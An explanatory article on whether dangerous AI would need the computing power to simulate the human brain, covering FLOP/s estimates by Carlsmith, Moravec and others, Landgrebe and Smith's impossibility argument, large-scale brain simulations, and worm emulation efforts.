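# Does dangerous AI require the computing power to simulate a human brain?

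## What is the argument about brains, computing power and dangerous AI?

In this debate, a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is one with an ability that could cause severe harm if somebody misused or misdirected it, such as breaking into defended computer networks unaided. A common argument that AI is nowhere near dangerous is that no computer can simulate the brain's roughly 86 billion nerve cells in real time, meaning one second of computing for each second of brain activity. The usual reply is that a machine need not copy a brain to do what a brain does, and that computers do many jobs with far fewer parts than a brain uses for them.

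Both sides rely on quantities, and a few terms are needed to understand them. A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own. According to Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Open Philanthropy, 2020), when the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and produce a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels down the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. There it can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to spike. *Hostages* (2026) gives the usual rough figures for the brain, which has 8.6 × 10^10 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (10^14 is a one followed by fourteen zeros) and uses about 20 watts of power.

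A bit is the smallest unit of stored information and has one of two values. A logic gate is a small circuit of a few transistors that turns one or more input bits into an output bit. Engineers combine gates to do arithmetic, including arithmetic on floating-point numbers, which computers store in a format like scientific notation. A FLOP is one such operation on two numbers, and FLOP/s is how many a machine performs each second. Brains do no floating-point arithmetic, so any FLOP/s figure for a brain is a translation of its activity into computer terms, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) warns. FLOP/s also leaves out memory and the speed at which data move, which often limit a computer's performance in practice.

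Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks, whose behaviour depends on parameters, the adjustable numbers that the system learns. Training sets the parameters once and takes a lot of computation, because it means running the system over and over. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained on about five million games. Running a system after training means using the finished parameters to produce output. *Hostages* estimates that the largest networks have 10^11 to 10^12 parameters. They train on about 10^13 words or pieces of words, whereas a person meets perhaps 10^8 to 10^9 words by adulthood. Parameters are only loosely comparable to synapses, although people often pair the two, because a synapse is a living junction whose strength keeps changing on several timescales.

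### The sceptic's premises

Written out, the doubt has four premises:

1. An AI can be dangerous only if it has human-level intelligence.
2. Human-level intelligence requires doing what the human brain does.
3. Doing what the brain does requires simulating its 86 billion neurons in real time.
4. Computers cannot run such a simulation.

If all four are true, AI cannot be dangerous. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, one character reasons that the brain is our only proof that general intelligence is possible, so perhaps nothing short of simulating it "neurotransmitter-by-neurotransmitter" will do. A bystander calls this a straw man and is told that people really would say it. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten did make a similar argument, that computers cannot simulate even one neuron because nobody has a complete model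 of what a neuron does. Another reader asked how much of a neuron one has to emulate to get the desired effects.

The argument sounds solid mainly because "doing what the brain does" has two meanings, and it is easy to switch between them partway through. The phrase can mean performing the same tasks at least as well, or going through the same internal steps, cell by cell. Human-level intelligence requires performing the tasks almost by definition, but nothing so far shows that this requires simulating neurons. A simulation is the obvious way to reproduce the internal steps, but somebody then has to show that intelligence depends on those steps.

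The claim that only human-level intelligence is dangerous is also shaky. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo lists systems that could have drastic effects without matching people across the board: very strong research tools, very strong persuasion tools, or an agent that is worse than humans in some ways and vastly better in others. Breaking into a network takes skill at a fairly narrow set of tasks.

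If a claim about what computers cannot do applies only to today's machines, it stops holding once someone builds a bigger one. A claim about all machines, including future ones, needs better support than the limits of current hardware.

### Enough and necessary

The sceptic's argument works only if dangerous AI needs the brain's computing power, but most research that puts a number on that power estimates how much would be enough. Carlsmith explains the difference by imagining someone who wants to build a brick bridge and knows of only one bridge, made of steel. They could work out how many bricks would do the work of that much steel and conclude that 100,000 are enough. They still wouldn't know the minimum, because they studied one bridge and derived no limits on how efficient bridge-building can be. Carlsmith's own best guess is likewise an estimate of what is enough. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s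 is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, with a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17. In his shorter summary of the report, he adds that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computing power is enough than to show that it is strictly required.

Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, made a point in the sceptic's favour. He told Carlsmith he expected that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of the brain's resources. If so, an AI would need nearly as much computing power as the brain to do those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim, and even if it is right, the sceptic would have to show that an AI must perform those tasks to do serious harm.

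The distinction also means that a machine isn't dangerous just because it exceeds the brain's estimated computing power. Somebody still has to create the software, and Carlsmith says repeatedly that this may be very hard.

### Three questions about FLOP/s

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) shows how much FLOP/s estimates depend on the question being asked. He separates three questions: how many FLOP/s simulating a brain requires, how many human intelligence requires, and how many a human brain can perform.

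Tegmark reports that published estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain are typically around 10^17 FLOP/s. That is roughly the power of the fastest supercomputer of 2016, which cost about $300 million. He says the figure would be far higher if the simulation had to model molecules. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites earlier estimates ranging from 10^15 to 10^30.

He uses himself as the test case for how much computation a brain can perform. Multiplying two 19-digit numbers with pencil and paper would take him many minutes, a rate of less than 0.01 FLOP/s. That is 19 orders of magnitude below the computing power needed to simulate his brain.

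Both figures measure how badly one kind of device imitates another, so neither shows which is more intelligent. A pocket calculator beats a physicist at arithmetic, but nobody thinks it is cleverer. The simulation figure reflects how much arithmetic a computer needs to reproduce cell chemistry. The pencil-and-paper figure reflects how poorly a brain does exact arithmetic, which it did not evolve to do. Tegmark compares this to asking how well a tractor does the work of a Formula One car, and vice versa.

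The question that matters for AI is how many FLOP/s human intelligence needs by any method, and he says nobody knows. The number could be well below what simulation needs, if programmers fit the software to the computers they have or engineers build more brain-like chips. He cites one attempt at a fairer comparison, by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec started with a task that brains and computers both do efficiently, the early image processing in the retina, and estimated that it takes about a billion FLOP/s. He judged that the whole brain does about ten thousand times more computation than a retina, which gives 10^13 FLOP/s, or about what an optimised $1,000 computer could do in 2015. Even this is an estimate for the brain's way of working, scaled up from one rather specialised part of it. The sceptic's argument uses the simulation figure as the figure for intelligence without giving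 a reason.

### Birds and aeroplanes

*The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses flight to illustrate why the swap fails. Someone who had seen birds but never an aeroplane might think that anything that flies must flap its wings. Similarly, someone who knew only brains might notice that a neuron needs about a millisecond to reset after a spike, and think that any small computing element must need the same pause. But transistors can switch at 800 GHz, some eight hundred million times faster. A neuron needs the millisecond because it is a living cell that has to pump ions through a membrane, which a transistor doesn't have to do.

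Sceptics often name some property of the brain that AI lacks and treat this as evidence that powerful AI is far off. For example, an ITPro column, *The human brain is far more complex than AI researchers imagine*, reports that researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to reproduce the activity of a single simulated neuron. This striking result raises the likely amount of computing power needed to simulate a brain. But Kokotajlo points out that evolution would have produced intricate brains whether or not a simpler design could do the same work, just as it produced birds that can soar and take off from rough ground, although early aeroplanes flew without these abilities. He concludes that sceptics have to argue both that the property is necessary and that engineers will not find it soon.

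A design that differs from nature's may work but be more or less efficient, and the history of flight includes examples of both. The research group AI Impacts (2020) compared animals and aircraft by the weight they carry over a given distance per unit of energy. By its average figures, the Wright Flyer was about fifty times less efficient than a wandering albatross, and a Boeing 747 is still between three and four times less efficient. The Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered aircraft, is about fifty times more efficient than the albatross. But if only distance per unit of energy is counted, a monarch butterfly is about 200 times more efficient than the Zephyr. A non-biological design can therefore start out far less efficient than a biological one and later become far more efficient, though the comparison depends partly on the measure used.

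*Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* cautions against pushing the comparison with aeroplanes too far, because the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds and kept the wing. Kokotajlo also collected data on old engines and found that powered flight arrived at about the time when engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. He calls this weak evidence because it is a single case. It still counts somewhat against using aeroplanes to show that biological benchmarks are useless, since the power requirement seems to have held even though the builders dropped the flapping.

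### Landgrebe and Smith: a limit that more computing cannot lift

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, make the strongest opposing case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least equal to human intelligence, is mathematically impossible, and that the limit "is not a matter of computer storage or processing speed". On their view, no amount of hardware would help, so their argument does not support the claim that the obstacle is a shortage of hardware.

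They argue that the only way to engineer an AGI is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, that is, to write a program that reproduces its behaviour. Such a program needs a mathematical model that predicts the behaviour, and they say nobody can build such models for complex systems such as the brain. They conclude that nobody will ever build an AGI, and add that machines will not reach the general cognitive performance of a crow either.

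The technical core of the argument is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) explains the idea with a gamble that is not ergodic, borrowed from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single gambler who keeps playing loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949.

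Machine learning picks the function with the smallest average error on its training examples. That average reliably predicts later errors only if later cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep generating situations from new distributions, so no sample of past behaviour is ever adequate.

The argument is that nobody could ever obtain the equations and the starting state of a brain's roughly 10^26 interacting particles. Its proponents are materialists, and they do not claim that a brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. Replying that brains are physical and computers can simulate physics therefore does not address their argument.

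Better replies challenge the standard Landgrebe and Smith set. Simon (2023), reviewing the book, agrees that most complex systems can't be solved exactly, even three bodies under gravity, and says that everyone therefore works with approximations. Landgrebe and Smith have to show that no approximation could ever be good enough, which is a far more ambitious claim. William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, concludes that they show it is impossible in practice with current mathematics, but not that it is logically impossible. They anticipate this objection and answer that the missing mathematics would have to be a bigger advance than the invention of calculus. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they say that machines can partly emulate the mind in the way a forecast partly emulates the weather. This comparison seems to help the critics, because people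 plan harvests by forecasts even though forecasts are partial.

The step about learning also has a gap. When the distribution shifts, good performance is no longer mathematically guaranteed, but it is still possible. Landgrebe and Smith do predict failure on sequences that are absent from the training material, but a system's performance on new problems can refute that prediction, whatever the mathematics of the brain turns out to be.

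Their claim that emulation is the only route to AGI plays the same role as the sceptic's premise about simulating neurons, and the flight comparison challenges it in the same way. They defend the claim at length, and the comparison alone does not refute it. But the anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) observes that the brain handles much besides intelligence, and that it is unclear how many of its processes a machine would need to emulate to be intelligent.

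If Landgrebe and Smith are right about all of this, there will be no AGI and, by a further argument in their book, no runaway process in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. But the conclusion that there will be no dangerous AI also requires the premise that only human-level intelligence is dangerous, and the book contains evidence against that premise. It quotes an ally, the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who thinks the more plausible dangers come from software that is not smart enough to avoid wreaking havoc on human institutions. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that language models are very effective at software engineering when people review the output carefully, and their proof does not limit how good a partial model can become at one harmful skill.

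## What would it take to simulate 86 billion neurons in real time, and has anyone done it?

The sceptic's fourth premise is that computers cannot simulate the brain's neurons in real time. Whether this is true depends on what the simulation has to include. A program can represent each neuron by one changing number, or it can track the atoms in the cell's membrane. Tracking atoms takes so much computation that nobody can do it for even one whole neuron over a useful length of time.

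### From one number to single atoms

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest models that produces spikes. It treats the cell as a small electrical circuit and follows only the voltage V across its membrane:

C dV/dt = −g(V − E) + I

Here I is the current arriving from other cells, and the capacitance C sets how quickly the voltage responds to it. The term −g(V − E) is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards its resting value E. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* puts the computation at 4 to 40 FLOP for each simulated millisecond.

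This model leaves out the ion channels that produce a real spike. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley included them in a 1952 model based on experiments with the giant nerve fibre of a squid. The Hodgkin-Huxley model calculates the sodium, potassium and leak currents separately and tracks how far the channels have opened. It has at least four changing quantities, compared with one in the simpler model. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that it requires from a few hundred to well over a thousand FLOP per millisecond.

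Neuron models that use more computation don't always fire more realistically. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published a roadmap for brain emulation, a simulation that reproduces the internal causes of a particular brain's behaviour. The roadmap includes a comparison by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who counted how many features of real neurons each model can reproduce. The Hodgkin-Huxley model reproduced 19 and needed 1,200 FLOP per simulated millisecond. Izhikevich's own model, which has two changing quantities and no ion channels, reproduced 21 and needed 13 FLOP. That low figure depends partly on the settings, since the same model can need hundreds or thousands of FLOP per millisecond when a programmer wants higher accuracy. Still, a modeller who cares only about when neurons fire may be able to skip most of the biophysics.

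All these models treat the neuron as a single point. A real neuron has long branches, and its voltage differs from one part to another, so more detailed models divide the cell into compartments and solve the equations for each one. The computation required rises roughly in proportion to the number of compartments. Two to five may be enough in many situations, but some models use thousands.

Molecular dynamics adds more detail by simulating individual atoms. A typical run covers between a trillionth and a billionth of a second, and even the best hardware reaches only a few millionths. Ion channels often take milliseconds or longer to open, so researchers use these simulations to learn how channels work and then put the results into models that need less computing power.

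### The arithmetic for a whole brain

For the neurons alone, the cost is the number of neurons times the FLOP per millisecond times 1,000 milliseconds:

- Integrate-and-fire: 8.6 × 10^10 × (4 to 40) × 1,000 = 3.4 × 10^14 to 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s
- Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment: 8.6 × 10^10 × 1,200 × 1,000 ≈ 10^17 FLOP/s

El Capitan, an American supercomputer, can do about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, 17 times the larger figure. If a simulation only had to compute the neurons, the sceptic's premise would be false for either model.

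But the brain has at least a thousand synapses for every neuron, each with its own state. Updating 10^14 synapses every 0.1 milliseconds, a common time step, takes 10^18 updates for each second of brain activity. Even at one FLOP per update, that is hundreds or thousands of times the computation needed for the integrate-and-fire neurons. With 10^15 synapses, it would be ten times more.

Most of those updates do little, because most synapses are quiet at any given moment. Neurons in the resting human cortex often fire only 0.5 to 4 times a second. An event-driven program saves computation by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. At one spike per neuron per second, it makes 10^14 updates instead of 10^18. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that this method lowers the total by a couple of orders of magnitude or more. The saving shrinks in dense, active networks, where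 managing the queue of spikes takes more computation. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are also hard to simulate this way because their currents change continuously.

The range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s mentioned earlier comes from Sandberg and Bostrom. It is so wide because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs, and each finer level adds more things to update. According to AI Impacts (2015), participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop found three levels most plausible, at 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s. The lowest covers a network of spiking neurons, the middle one covers the cells' electrical behaviour in detail, and the highest adds the chemicals involved in their metabolism. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives 2019, 2033 and 2044 as the earliest years in which Sandberg and Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach these levels. Today's fastest machines exceed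 10^18 FLOP/s but would need to be thousands of times faster to reach 10^22.

On raw arithmetic alone, the premise is false for a network of simple spiking neurons but true for a detailed electrical model. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is an estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities, so it does not show which level of detail matters.

### The runs so far

Several teams have run networks with about as many neurons as a human brain, but none reports reaching real time. The table gives each run's real-time factor, the seconds of computing needed for one second of brain activity. Sandberg and Bostrom describe the 2005 run. The K computer figures come from a survey of earlier work in *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The same group, based at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes its own model, the Digital Brain, in *Simulation and assimilation of the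 digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2024). *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest run and gives the size of the mouse model.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 27 processors (2005) | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | about 4.2 million |
| K computer, 82,944 nodes (2014) | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | about 2,480 |
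| K computer, 63,504 nodes | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | 322 |
| Digital Brain, 14,012 GPUs (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | about 32 |
| CerebroSim, LineShine (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | not stated |

Matching the brain's number of neurons is the easy part. Izhikevich did this in 2005 on a small cluster, with a program that regenerated the connections between neurons whenever it needed them instead of storing them. Simulating one second of brain activity took 50 days. As Sandberg and Bostrom point out, the model is a poor basis for brain emulation, because a program that doesn't store its connections cannot hold the ones measured in a real brain.

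Japan's K computer was a supercomputer made of tens of thousands of linked computers, called nodes. In the 2014 run, it took about 41 minutes to simulate one second of activity in a network with 2% of the brain's neurons. The other K run in the table simulated three times as many neurons nearly eight times faster, on fewer nodes. Both runs used the same machine, so the improvement must have come from the software and the choice of model.

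The Digital Brain is the fastest reported simulation of a network with as many neurons as the human brain. It ran on 14,012 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 times and 118.8 seconds at 30 times. The 2023 preprint and the later version report the same figures. Lu and colleagues used integrate-and-fire neurons with fewer connections than real ones. Each neuron had an average of at most 1,000 incoming synapses, while a real neuron can have as many as 10,000.

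The mouse cortex simulation has about a ten-thousandth of the human brain's neurons but far more detail in each. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* reports that it covers 86 connected brain regions and ran on Fugaku, another Japanese supercomputer. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), a personal blog post, reports that the simulation takes about 32 seconds to compute one second of brain activity and models each neuron as a tree of interacting compartments.

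That run allows a rough check on the roadmap. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s for it, and it ran 32 times slower than real time. Running it in real time would therefore take about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and simulating 86 billion neurons in the same detail would take about 2 × 10^21. This crudely assumes that every human neuron needs as much computation as a mouse cortical neuron, but the result is within a factor of five of the roadmap's 10^22 for detailed electrical behaviour. The result is also roughly a thousand times what El Capitan can do.

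CerebroSim goes back to integrate-and-fire neurons and has twice as many synapses as the Digital Brain. It ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen that ranked first in the TOP500 in June 2026 (Kovac, 2026, *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings*). In one set of tests, the computation in the main phase took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds. Feng and colleagues do not state how much brain activity that covered, so the timing doesn't show how the simulation's speed compared with real time.

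Some figures in news coverage are estimates of what a machine could simulate, not results from completed runs. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* describes plans at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany for a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, which is the estimated capacity of the JUPITER supercomputer. Hackaday's *The Challenges Of Simulating A Human Brain On A Supercomputer* (2026) reports an estimate that the whole of Leonardo Booster, a supercomputer rated at 6 megawatts compared with the brain's 20 or so watts, could simulate about 10% of the human cortex's connections.

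### Why the processors spend their time waiting

CerebroSim sustained 24.44 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 1% of the theoretical peak of its 18,432 nodes (120.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s each, or 2.2 × 10^18 in total).

A processor simulating spikes spends more time fetching data than computing with it. When a simulated neuron fires, the program has to find the neurons it connects to, which may number in the thousands and are scattered across memory. For each of them, it does little more than add a small amount to an incoming current. Processors are fastest in the opposite case, when the numbers they need sit close together in memory and each one goes through many operations.

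Many of the target neurons are also on other nodes, so the spike has to cross the network. In CerebroSim the average message was 357 bytes, but network links usually approach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes. Feng and colleagues calculate that a message this small would use about 4.4% of a link's capacity, so they bundle messages going the same way. They also make use of the time real signals take to travel along nerve fibres, by sending spikes that are due many steps later while the processors work on something else. These changes made the whole program 59% to 262% faster than it was with standard communication routines.

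Memory size is a problem too. Storing a target, a strength and a delay for each of 100 trillion synapses, at four bytes per value, would take 1.2 million gigabytes, roughly all the fast memory on the nodes CerebroSim used. Feng and colleagues' solution is similar to Izhikevich's. Their program can recreate a neuron's synapses from a random seed each time the neuron fires. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use to 21.8% of the baseline in a test on 144 nodes. But recreating synapses works only if they never change, because a program has to store any changes caused by learning.

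Hardware trends have made the imbalance worse. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, every two years peak FLOP/s has roughly tripled, while the speed of memory has grown 1.6 times and the speed of links between chips 1.4 times. The report estimates that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10^14 FLOP/s, which a single high-end GPU can supply, but also 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, several times what the same GPU has.

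Adding more machines does not necessarily fix this. When Feng and colleagues spread a half-brain model over 18,432 nodes instead of 9,216, its scaling efficiency fell from 93% to 71%, because each node had too little computation to keep it busy while data moved between nodes. This is evidence for the sceptic's view that the gap to real time is harder to close than the FLOP/s figures suggest.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that simulating a human brain with five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and synapses whose strength varies briefly with use would take a cluster close in capability to Colossus, which xAI built from 100,000 GPUs to train AI. The estimate assumes that the links between chips can carry data fast enough, which they may not. Even so, the report concludes that real-time emulation of a human brain may be feasible in the not-too-distant future.

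These difficulties are also specific to reproducing the brain's sparse, uneven wiring on general-purpose computers. *Digital Twin Brain* describes that wiring as inherently mismatched with how existing machines connect their parts. An AI would face the same bottleneck only if it needed the same wiring.

### A brain-sized network is not a brain

CerebroSim and the Digital Brain simulate as many neurons as a human brain has, but they would not think even if they ran in real time, for reasons that have little to do with speed.

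Neither model can learn or form new memories, because the strengths of its synapses stay fixed while the simulation runs. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they consider the biological evidence too limited to set learning rules for the whole brain.

Their wiring is also statistical. Both teams started from brain scans, which divide the brain into small blocks. In the preprint version of the Digital Brain, the blocks are cubes three millimetres wide, and one in the cortex contains about 834,000 neurons on average. The scans indicate roughly how strongly the blocks connect to one another, but not which way a connection runs. The program then draws the individual connections at random to match those strengths. If a person's memories and skills depend on which particular neurons connect, the model has none of them.

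Lu and colleagues compared their model with a real brain by adjusting the strength of the model's synapses until its simulated scan signals followed those of one person at rest. The average correlation reached 0.93. This is limited support for the model, because they had tuned it to those same signals and each signal averages over a whole block of neurons. Very different settings of individual neurons could produce the same average.

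The team also tried a task in which the person rated how pleasant a series of pictures was. The model couldn't take pictures as input, so the team inferred from the person's own scans what input the visual area must have received, and fed that in. The correlation between simulated and real activity averaged 0.53 across the brain. The team could then predict the person's ratings from the model's activity, with a correlation of 0.575 over 30 trials. This suggests that activity spreads through the model along roughly the right routes. It doesn't show that the model can judge a picture, because the input came from a brain that was looking at it.

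Simulating the brain's wiring more accurately would require data that nobody has. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Researchers have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Images of an entire human brain at that resolution would fill at least 2 zettabytes, about an eighth of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. Even a complete wiring diagram would not show how each cell behaves, which requires recordings from living tissue. In one study of people undergoing brain surgery, a high-density probe recorded about 100 neurons at a time. Thomas Nowotny, a mathematical physicist at the University of Sussex whom Tangermann quotes, says that even with simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain."

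### The worm with 302 neurons

Computing power is not the main obstacle, since researchers have yet to finish simulating even the smallest nervous systems, which need little of it. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons by the usual count. Simulating all of them in real time with Hodgkin-Huxley models, at 1,200 FLOP per millisecond each, takes less than a billion FLOP/s. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that ordinary consumer hardware easily meets the computing and memory requirements. Biologists published the worm's wiring diagram, with about 5,000 chemical synapses, in 1986 and have since mapped the wiring of several more individuals.

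Yet there is no complete working copy of the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling but not learning or navigation by temperature. BAAIWorm, from 2024, connects a simulated nervous system to a simulated body and surroundings, and the body moves towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, but its developers could check only five of those against direct electrical recordings. They had to infer the settings for the others from neurons with similar functions.

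The worm's wiring diagram has also been less informative than people hoped. When researchers stimulated single neurons and measured responses across more than 23,000 pairs of neurons, the signals often did not go where they expected from the diagram. Some signals travel outside the synapses, carried by small proteins called neuropeptides, which no simulation of the worm yet includes, according to the report. As many as 40% to 50% of the synapses can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

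Researchers can also train an artificial neural network to predict the worm's neural activity from recordings, without modeling the biology. Simeon and colleagues did this in 2024 with data from 284 worms, and their predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds at most. The report extrapolates from their results that predicting about two minutes of activity would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

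## How much computing would be enough to match what a brain does?

The simulations described so far copy the brain's cells, but the sceptic's argument depends on how much computing power a machine would need to do the brain's tasks by any method. Carlsmith tries to estimate this in a report for Open Philanthropy, drawing on conversations with more than 30 experts. He defines a task purely by its inputs and outputs, so whether the machine is conscious makes no difference to the estimate. One example is reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it.

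In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) lists four methods for estimating how much computing would match what a brain does. They are based on the brain's working parts, a region whose job computers can imitate, the brain's energy supply, and the communication between its neurons. He trusts the first method most, though not very much.

### Counting spikes at synapses

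Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method. The idea behind it is that events inside a cell matter to a task only if they change the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry, provided it gets the signals right. Most signals are spikes arriving at synapses, so the calculation is:

synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike

- Low: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s
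- High: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

The lower figure is one FLOP per spike because a program can reproduce a spike's main effect on the next neuron with a single addition. It doesn't have to multiply, since a spike either arrives or doesn't. The upper figure of 100 FLOP covers some of what a single addition leaves out. For example, the channels that a spike opens take time to close, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for modeling this, which leaves the remaining 60 as a margin.

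The answer depends heavily on the firing rate, which many older estimates set at 10 or even 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith's Open Philanthropy report uses much lower rates because spikes take energy. Peter Lennie, a neuroscientist, calculated in 2003 that neurons averaging 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He put the actual average in the cortex at 0.16. Direct recordings often give higher rates, perhaps because electrodes tend to miss cells that rarely fire. Using four spikes a second, the top of the range given earlier for resting cortex, would raise Carlsmith's high figure only fourfold.

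The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same kind of formula with different numbers. He multiplied 10^14 synapses by about 200 signals a second each to get roughly 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005 he allowed 1,000 calculations for each signal, to cover interactions in a neuron's branches, which gave 10^19 as an upper limit for simulating a brain closely enough to preserve its owner's personality. Most of the difference from Carlsmith's estimate comes from the rate of 200 signals a second. At 0.1 to 1 signals a second, the same 10^14 synapses and 1,000 calculations per signal would give between 10^16 and 10^17 calculations per second.

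A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. This takes about as much computing as the synapses do, even though there are at least a thousand times fewer neurons. A program usually checks every neuron at every time step, perhaps 1,000 times a second, whereas a synapse receives a spike once a second or less. A very simple firing rule, applied every 10 milliseconds, takes 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Izhikevich's model takes about 10^15 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model takes about 10^17, but Carlsmith thinks it is more detailed than the brain's tasks require.

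The computing needed for learning is harder to estimate, because nobody knows what rule the brain uses to change its synapses. In the simplest candidates, a synapse gets stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the cells on either side of it, and each update takes perhaps three to five FLOP. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, would roughly double the computing a network needs without learning. Both fit within 100 FLOP per spike. In more elaborate theories, each synapse has several interacting variables, so that new memories don't wipe out old ones, and might need up to 30 times as much computing as a simple synapse.

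Carlsmith's Open Philanthropy report estimates that synaptic signals, firing and learning would each take roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith says in a note that he did not analyse the three independently, so the matching ranges don't confirm one another. He started with one FLOP per spike and then checked how much an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover.

His range also assumes that event-driven simulation saves computation. Without that saving, even one FLOP per synapse per millisecond would come to 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP/s, so the computing power needed could exceed the top of his range.

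### Scaling up from the eye

Moravec's estimate from the retina, mentioned earlier, is an example of what Carlsmith calls the functional method. The retina sends its results to the rest of the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports whether its own patch of the image contains an edge or some movement. In his experience with robot vision, detecting either took about 100 calculations. He allowed ten detections a second, since people cannot tell separate images apart much faster than that:

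10^6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

Moravec scaled his estimate for the retina up to the whole brain by comparing their weights. According to Carlsmith's Open Philanthropy report, he took the retina to weigh 0.02 grams and the brain to be about 75,000 times heavier, which he rounded to 100,000. This gave 10^14 calculations per second for the brain, ten times the figure that Tegmark attributes to him. But Sarpeshkar puts the retina's weight at 0.4 grams, which would reduce the factor to less than 4,000.

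The retina also does more than Moravec allowed for. It anticipates where a moving object is going, adjusts to the light, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes of the retina's output cells in response to natural images. By Carlsmith's rough calculation, a network trained on salamander cells needs about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell and one trained on primate cells about 10^8, compared with 1,000 FLOP/s per cell under Moravec's method. With a million output cells, the networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone.

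The choice of what to scale by then makes a further difference:

| Scaling by | Brain compared with retina | Starting from Moravec's 10^9 | Starting from the networks' 10^13 to 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^19 |
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^18 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 |

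Estimates based on the retina run from 10^12 to 10^20, so they don't narrow the answer much. Carlsmith treats the network figures as weak evidence that his own range is too low. They depend on the size of the network the researchers happened to build, and nobody has shown that it has to be that large. The retina is also less adaptable and more specialised than most of the brain.

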